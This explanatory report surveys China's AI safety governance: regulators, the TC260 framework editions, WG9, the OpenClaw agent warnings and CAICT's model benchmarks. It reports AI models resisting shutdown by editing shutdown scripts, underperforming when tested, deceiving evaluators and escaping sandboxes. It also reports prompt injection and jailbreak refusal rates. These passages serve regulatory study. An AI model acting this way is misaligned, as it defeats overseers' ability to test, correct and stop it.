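# AI safety and governance research in China: who does it and how it reaches readers abroad

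## Background: what "AI safety" means in China and who regulates AI

Research on AI safety and governance in China covers the harms that advanced AI systems may cause and the tests, technical standards and rules that could prevent them. A few state bodies, laboratories and university institutes do most of it. Nearly all belong to institutions with a wider mission, such as industrial policy, model building or teaching.

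In February 2025, a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which are national bodies that test advanced models. Its membership gives an idea of who works in the field. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight members. Two are government think tanks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are also members. The other three are research laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Some newer bodies, including the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, were not on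 the list. Neither was the best-known independent group, Concordia AI, which Kwan Yee Ng described in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, as a "Beijing based social enterprise" working on AI safety and governance.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for "safety" in "AI safety", anquan (安全), also means "security". DigiChina points out that it is part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. It is also loaded in official language, because balancing anquan with development is one of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's core messages. English translators have to choose one meaning each time, and their choice shapes what readers expect to find.

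National standard GB/T 45654-2025, which covers chatbots and other generative AI services, shows the difficulty of choosing between "security" and "safety" in English. Its Chinese drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less deliberate abuse or sabotage. Someone who sees only the first title will expect rules against hackers, while the second suggests something closer to what Western laboratories test for. Neither title indicates that violations of "core socialist values"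 are at the top of the standard's list of 31 risks, a point that China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) stressed. That category includes undermining national unity and endangering national security.

Official English translations use both "safety" and "security" for anquan. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, administers that standard and also publishes a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, which it calls the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in English. The English text of the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, switches between "security" and "safety" within a few lines. The Chinese concept is broad enough to cover both. In the 2026 edition, anquan risks include models that refuse an order to shut down and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips.

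### Frontier models and their risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The line moves as models improve. Two Chinese ministries proposed a way to draw it in October 2026, in draft export controls. As Alex Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarised the draft, a model would fall under the frontier heading if it met any one of these tests:

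- it has two trillion or more parameters (the numerical values that a model acquires in training);
- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it ranks in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard, for instance for intelligence or usage.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size test somewhat differently, as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. In both accounts the thresholds are for export licences, and nobody has proposed them as a general definition.

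Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person directs the system to do harm, for example to break into a network or design a pathogen. TC260's framework divides misuse more finely, with different Chinese words for mistaken use (误用), abusive use (滥用) and malicious use (恶用).

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, while Anthropic and OpenAI, their leading American rivals, keep their parameters private, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. According to TC260, users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot then repair every copy. TC260 also sees weaknesses in closed models, because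 the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders have trouble auditing them.

### The ministries and the Party commissions above them

The China analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide that he wrote after the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, set out who does what. He warned that parts of his account are informed speculation, since outsiders can see little of the rivalry between offices. Five bodies matter most here:

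- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and is the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI regulations.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, often through CAICT.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries, a task that the leadership apparently gave it after the debut of ChatGPT and never made public.
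- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on the long-term course of science and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates.

Commissions of the Chinese Communist Party rank above all of these bodies. They provide political direction and approval, while the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC write nearly all the regulations. The two levels overlap. The CAC is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its website carries both names. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. Since 2023, the science ministry has also housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top leadership body.

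China Media Project describes a different chain of command, with the CAC directly under the Party's propaganda department. But the two accounts agree on the agency's character, which Sheehan calls Party-centric, focused on content and ideology, and largely domestic in outlook. That character explains much about the first tests the CAC designed.

### From binding law to voluntary standard

Ng sorts China's AI rules into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Statute belongs above the regulations as a further layer. In October 2025 the legislature added a clause to the Cybersecurity Law that commits the state to supporting AI's development as well as regulating its safety, as Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* reported.

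China has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted on 4 November 2026. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but by the following year Ng could cite a senior legislative official who preferred to adapt existing rules and try out local policies first. The State Council, China's cabinet, later promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation in a plan translated in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). An NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said on 3 November that the work was speeding up. According to *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Wang said that the rules would cover areas from data to computing resources and that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He gave no date for a law in that report.

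In the meantime, China governs AI mainly through binding regulations. The three foundational ones each cover one kind of technology: recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes) and generative AI. Since September 2025, a further measure has required providers to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The status of policy guidelines is less clear. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour.

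National standards can be mandatory or voluntary, and the "T" in GB/T marks a voluntary one. Work has begun on a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 also issues practice guides, which carry less weight than a national standard. A September 2025 guide sorts safety incidents at AI services into four grades and sets out when a provider should alert the authorities immediately.

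The AI Safety Governance Framework is even less binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework has no mandatory force, but that regulators can judge a company's conduct against it. His remark applies even more strongly to voluntary standards, because the CAC enforces some of them through its registration system.

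### Registration and testing before release

Interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require an assessment and a filing for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots. A provider with its own model files it for national approval (备案, bei'an). A company that only builds on a model already on file, for instance by sending its users' questions to that model, registers with the local branch of the CAC instead. Once live, the product must display the model's name and its filing number.

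By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 1,245 generative AI services on file and its local branches had registered 955 applications, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations from September and October. They are not counts of Chinese models or Chinese AI companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

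Before filing, the provider assesses its own service as GB/T 45654 describes. It samples each source of training data and must drop any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It also keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, adds to it every month and checks a sample of the model's output. At least 90 per cent of the sample must be free of all 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that plainly invite illegal content, and it must answer all others, so a provider cannot pass by having the model refuse every question that looks sensitive.

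The standard is officially voluntary, but its introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing, and China Media Project concludes that no model can launch legally in China without meeting the CAC's standards. CSET's translators were less sure about the stricter clauses, given how fast Chinese companies release new models and how hard they compete. A CAC campaign in 2025 targeted unfiled AI products, and by June platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 offending AI agents at the city regulator's direction, according to Mondaq.

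The CAC built this system for what it calls "content security". Sheehan describes the core motive as keeping AI from disrupting the state's existing controls on online content. CSET noted in its translation that the February 2024 technical document on which the standard was based included guidance on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. One of the drafting bodies also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

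Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project article, sees this as a warning to Western readers who think Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are converging. He asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two of them only made statements about the government's care for minority cultures. One question to three chatbots is weak evidence, but the order of risks in the standard supports his case much better, at least on what a provider must test before release.

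Regulators also consider other risks. Ng reported that the same February 2024 document advised providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, though it set no concrete tests for them and the first draft of the national standard omitted these risks. Ng argued that officials could add such tests to the registry later if they became worried enough. Two years later, Sheehan found that the CAC and the bodies under it were also paying attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents, and that a new TC260 working group, WG9, was leading work on many of the resulting standards. But in September, Kyle Chan (2026) still judged in *China is scared of AI* that China's regulations aim mainly at political and social risks, so officials' concerns seem to have broadened faster than the mandatory tests.

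The standard also does not cover models that a laboratory trains and uses only on its own premises, however capable they are, because it defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public. Changing the question bank would not close this gap.

### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: The State Council's AI development plan declares that China will take an active part in global AI governance.
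- 2018: CAICT publishes a framework for AI security, before an international AI safety community has taken shape.
- 2023: The generative AI rules take effect in August. China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative days before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, and signs the summit's declaration in November.
- July 2024: A plenary meeting of the Party's leadership calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.
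- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) records.
- February 2025: CnAISDA makes its debut at the Paris AI summit.
- 15 September 2025: Version 2.0 of the framework appears, according to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.
- 1 November 2025: GB/T 45654 takes effect.
- 27 December 2025: The CAC publishes draft rules for human-like AI companions, with security assessments at launch and at set numbers of users, as described by Picozza (2026), in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*.
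- July 2026: Xi tells the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", in the words of The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.
- 14 September 2026: TC260 releases version 3.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports.
- 16 October 2026: The commerce and science ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies.
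- 6 November 2026: The legislature ratifies the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization and removes the minister of industry, Li Lecheng, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: The CAC opens a single online filing system for generative AI, algorithms and deep synthesis and closes the old algorithm registry, as announced in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

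## Regulators and standards bodies: how a risk becomes a technical standard

China went from naming unlabelled AI-generated content as a risk to legally requiring labels in about a year. In September 2024, TC260 listed the risk in the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, because people may not realise that they are dealing with a machine. The framework also called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels. In January 2025, TC260 published the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a draft plan of the standards that the framework would need. A binding measure began requiring the labels that September. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that some labelling standards were in effect by October.

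The usual sequence has five steps:

1. Officials or researchers notice a risk, often because of an incident or a popular new product.
2. Expert bodies working under the CAC's guidance add it to the framework and suggest countermeasures.
3. TC260 decides which entries need standards and publishes a plan.
4. A working group drafts each standard, with help from institutes and companies that answer an open call.
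5. A regulator may then make compliance compulsory, for example by checking it when a company files a model.

Labelling was a relatively easy case because the CAC already regulated deepfakes and other online content. In its 2024 framework, TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a certain threshold, a more ambitious idea that has made less progress. The CAC still decides which public services must file by whether they can sway opinion, regardless of the model's capacity.

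Binding rules sometimes come before technical standards. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued binding measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. CAICT and another standards institute then announced plans for standards on how the committees should work, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Standards can also start with industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told China Central Television that trade bodies could bring users and security firms together to write group standards, and even industry or national ones.

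### The three editions of the framework

TC260 has released an edition every September since 2024, during National Cybersecurity Week, but the bodies in charge of drafting have changed. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, organised the work on version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in that edition's acknowledgements. For version 3.0, Xinhua names two other bodies close to the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, counts 26 participating institutes, universities and companies.

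Version 1.0 has two classes of risk. Inherent risks, such as invented facts or a hidden backdoor, come from flaws in models, data and computing systems. Application risks come from how people use AI, and range from leaked business secrets to automated cyberattacks. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which cover wider effects on jobs, energy use and education, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The English text of version 1.0 contains only the first two classes, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places all three in that version.

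Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely. The same model could therefore be rated low as a translation aid and much higher in the control room of a power grid. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather general and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects the regulators of each sector to adapt it to their own field. TC260 also began work on a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications and, ten days after the release, invited organisations to help draft it.

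The safety guidelines in version 1.0 address each type of user or company separately. From version 2.0 on, they follow the stages of a system's life, from research through deployment to daily use. Jiang described this as a change from a static list of risks to a method for managing the full life cycle. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 measures in the 2.0 guidelines, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version and vulnerability checks on third-party tools.

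Version 3.0 keeps the three classes but gives much more space to AI agents and to embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. TC260 sorts agent risks by whether the failure occurs in an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls or its memory. With robots, a model's factual error can injure somebody, and a fault in one machine can spread through a warehouse or a fleet. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the framework a yardstick for regulators, described the inclusion of agents and robots as a structural shift. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he said that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible effects outside it.

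A new appendix on agents, as OhmyNews describes it, says that each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve its high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Version 3.0 also proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision, with entry conditions for each sector and some exemptions from liability.

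| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Grading | General idea of grading AI systems | Five risk levels | Five risk levels |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk, listed under ethics | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; prevention becomes a principle | Reported behaviour of existing models, as well as future risk |
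| Cyberattacks | A tool for human attackers | Not a main area of change | Also attacks that an agent starts by itself |

### What the editions say on loss of control

Loss of control comes last among the ethical risks in version 1.0, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 treated it as a future risk, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. TC260 proposed no technical countermeasure specific to this risk. The closest it came was to call for emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety.

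In version 2.0, TC260 added the possibility that an AI system could suddenly become much more intelligent and then seek power, as The Straits Times noted. It also made preventing loss of control a governance principle and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the need for people to keep the final decision. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

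By version 3.0, TC260 was describing some of this behaviour as a defect of existing models. An entry under inherent risks covers models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box beside it lists reported cases in which models changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

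TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company. The break-in resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, by escaped OpenAI agents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed test environments) and attack external production systems, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported. If the box does describe the July intrusion, an incident abroad entered China's national catalogue of risks in about two months. The box is poor evidence of how often models behave like this, because it includes no tests by TC260, but it is better evidence of which reports Chinese regulators take seriously.

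The framework's general sections also changed. In 2024, TC260 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. In 2026, it added threats to human survival and development. In the preface, TC260 says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could escape human control.

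### Weapons and cyberattacks

In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advised developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training and to trace what customers use AI systems for. Sheehan and Singer mention the advice on training data when they describe the deeper treatment of catastrophic risks in version 2.0, but TC260 had already given it a year earlier.

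Version 2.0 did add a warning that extremists could gain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Removing dangerous material from the training data offers little protection against this, because the model can still retrieve it after training. In early September 2026, a headline in AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged risks from combining AI and biology. Version 3.0 came out days later, and OhmyNews reports that it includes all the catastrophic risks being discussed in the United States. Its own commentary is mostly about agents and robots.

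In version 2.0, TC260 also discussed the risks of open-weight models, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the subject. It warned that criminals could use these models to train "malicious models" more easily, and that flaws in a base model could spread to every product built on it. The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

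The change between 2024 and 2026 is easier to see in the entry on cyberattacks. The 2024 entry is about people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or send phishing emails. In version 3.0, TC260 adds that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. It also describes an agent that has a legitimate task but decides by itself to attack a system, and does so without warning. Nobody has misused the agent here, so the usual line between misuse and loss of control is hard to draw.

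### WG9, the working group on AI safety

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group for AI safety standards, WG9. Until then, a special group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. It has four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT;
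- Wei Kai, from CAICT;
- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security;
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

The chair's laboratory does technical research, while CNCERT answers to the CAC, CAICT to the industry ministry, and the police institute to the Ministry of Public Security. This probably helps when a standard needs support from several ministries, but it also gives each of them a chance to slow a draft down. Sheehan expects the group to become central to how the Chinese party-state understands and handles frontier risks.

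At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classification and grading of AI applications by security risk;
- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are;
- security of human-like interactive services;
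- agent safety;
- safety guardrails, the controls that block harmful requests and outputs;
- data security and protection of personal information.

Neither loss of control nor biological misuse is on the list by name, although standards for agents and guardrails could cover parts of both. Earlier standards followed a similar pattern. In early 2025, AI Safety in China (2025) reported that plans for technical standards included frontier risks. It later noted that China's first national standards on AI security, finalized that year, still dealt with current harms. A risk can therefore appear in the catalogue and the plans without reaching a finished standard.

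WG9 is also responsible for proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. As of April 2026, the only published plan was the one from January 2025, which TC260 had based on version 1.0 of the framework. AI Safety in China said that a revision might be one of the group's first tasks and that its timing would indicate how fast standards would follow. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, now has a stake in the group's success because it became a member of WG9 that spring.

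### OpenClaw: from a warning to eight proposed standards

OpenClaw is an AI agent tool that spread quickly in China in early 2026. Government warnings began on 5 February, when the industry ministry reported through its vulnerability database that certain versions had relatively high security risks. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that the tool could misunderstand what its user wanted, run a malicious plugin, or be tricked into leaking data by instructions hidden on a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

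A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the name OpenClaw, and warned that the tool could help spread misinformation. Posts about the manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Users of the messaging service WeChat forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

The next documents gave practical advice. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide on OpenClaw, from choosing a cloud service and installing the software to removing it. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-linked industry body, concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practice and running security tests. AI Safety in China reports that researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed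 a vulnerability and supplied a patch, and that the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool.

TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents in general. It sorted their risks by four abilities (perception, planning, memory and action) and identified 11 threats, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats were practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also suggested limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China read as a sign of some concern about loss of human control.

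The report proposed eight new standards, none of which binds companies yet, and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents and the grading of agent applications.

Before OpenClaw, Chinese bodies were already drafting a national standard on agent security frameworks and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. The newsletter's view that OpenClaw sped up this work is plausible, since the report came only about three months after the first warning. But a 90-page report with eight proposals is a lot to produce in that time, so TC260 had probably begun before OpenClaw became popular.

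In May, the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued their guidelines on agents. In September, version 3.0 gave agents their own section and appendix. Reuters reported the same month that a mandatory standard on agent safety was being drafted, and that standard would take agents to the fifth step.

### Where the process stops short of a duty

TC260's September 2025 guide to emergency response is detailed but has no legal force. According to AI Safety in China, the guide covers three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, data breaches and tampering, and cyberattacks. A provider grades an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. Misinformation on a scale that threatens national security gets the top grade, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one grade lower.

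Before an incident, the provider should form a response team, hold drills and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. During an incident, it should classify the event, contain it and report it to the regulator. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. An audit should follow. AI Safety in China describes the reporting of significant incidents as a requirement, but a TC260 practice guide cannot impose one by itself, so a regulator would need another rule to punish a company for failing to report.

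The guide is also narrower than the framework. It refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and leaves out loss of control and all other dangerous misuse. It is for providers of AI services and mostly concerns harmful output and attacks on those services, so it does not clearly cover an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network. Even so, response teams and reporting channels would help in such a case, and adding a new type of incident to their work is easier than building them from nothing.

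The revised Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its AI clause places no duty on developers. The clause, Article 20, is part of the first revision of the 2017 law. It commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. It is in the chapter on "support and promotion", which deals with what the state will do. It names no particular AI risk, not even AI-assisted cyberattacks. AI Safety in China interprets the clause as a policy signal and as part of a wider practice of adding AI provisions to existing laws.

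A lack of tests can also delay enforcement of a duty. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told China Central Television that China combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre said that regular professional tests were still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Both men work for bodies that helped to draft version 3.0 of the framework. Without regular tests in those three areas, regulators would have little basis for judging whether a company follows the parts of the framework that cover them.

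### Influence without new laws?

After version 2.0 appeared, Geopolitechs argued that the CAC had stopped rushing to issue binding AI rules and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Much supports this view. The CAC guides the committee, and its subordinate bodies draft the catalogue. Each new edition also lets the agency tell other regulators and companies which risks to consider, long before lawmakers agree on a general AI law.

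The voluntary framework's influence still depends on the CAC's binding powers. Companies have reason to read it closely because the CAC also decides whether their chatbots can launch. In 2023, Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, according to Outlook India. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a comparable voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its own framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States.

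Later events fit the part of the claim about new hard law less well. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. The agencies did relax some of the draft's requirements. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, but the agencies replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had predicted that the agencies would drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale.

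The CAC therefore still writes binding rules, mainly for content, children and consumer services. The Geopolitechs description better fits how it handles frontier risks, at least until the mandatory agent standard is ready.

Another explanation is that the framework is mainly for foreign readers. TC260 publishes an English translation with each edition, and it presented the first as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer considered this explanation for version 2.0 but judged the audience to be mainly domestic, because the framework had already led to Chinese standards. They also noted that version 2.0 came out at a domestic event in mid-September, and that China presented a different AI initiative at United Nations meetings the following week. Version 3.0 came out shortly before a meeting between Xi and President Trump, but this is weak evidence of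 a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 had released the earlier versions in the same week of the previous two years.

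## State testing of models and what companies have promised

Chinese rules do not require developers of frontier models to conduct regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that the system relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and inform the government promptly. ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, highlighted her remark. Voluntary tests and company promises fill part of the gap, and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is involved in both.

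CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its AI safety institute, has not taken on model testing as the British and American institutes have. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the network did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

### How a CAICT test round works

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It works with the AIIA, the state-linked industry alliance, which gets companies to take part. For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models in March and scheduled the tests for June and July. It would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The round had five categories, and ChinAI picked out an example from each:

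- safety of the AI itself: how well coding models resist misuse and avoid errors;
- safety of platforms: whether a company's platform for developing large models is trustworthy;
- safety of applications: AI smartphones;
- AI used for security: how far agents can automate security work;
- infrastructure: how much of the coding an AI system does on its own.

At least two of these examples measure what AI can do for its users, and a good score there says little about danger.

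Companies choose whether to enter these tests, which is the main difference from the assessment that a public chatbot needs before the CAC will accept its filing. According to CAICT, Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods, but the foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while the Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

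CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models. Readers can learn how Chinese models perform as a group but seldom which ones did badly, so the results put little public pressure on any single company.

The published results have also varied in scope. The first benchmark, in 2024, covered unusual topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. ChinAI reported that all 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk to this one subject, but later corrected himself because he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models.

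### The 2025 test of coding models

In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 open-source models that write or analyse computer code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from the GLM family of Zhipu AI (now known abroad as Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results that November. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as requests to write malware. It asked the models to write programs from descriptions (text-to-code), rewrite existing programs (code-to-code) and explain programs (code-to-text).

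CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported the main figures:

- In text-to-code tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.
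- When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted in 53.7 per cent of cases.

CAICT considered text-to-code tasks high-risk and saw less potential for misuse in code-to-text tasks. Its overall rating for the group was medium.

These are CAICT's own figures, and neither Ding nor Concordia AI reports a published replication by an outside body. But CAICT did not build the models, and its parent ministry promotes the companies that did. CAICT therefore had little reason to exaggerate the models' weaknesses, which makes the poor refusal rates more believable.

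CAICT has also reported on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It called this a new type of content security risk. A filter on the final answer can miss sensitive content in the earlier steps. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 per cent higher under attacks designed to lead it astray. It is hard to tell how serious that is without the starting rate.

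Researchers at Peking University also found that a short, harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random characters, could send R1 into reasoning that never ended. This is a reliability fault that could be used to waste a provider's computing power, and it is unrelated to a model escaping control.

### Why CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

On 24 November 2025, CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety, after long reports in 2023 and 2024. The report proposed setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. It rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, one step below leaks from chatbots.

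| Priority | What CAICT put there | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Risks already present in current systems; no specific examples | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
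| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage; threats of limited scope | Little harm possible at present |

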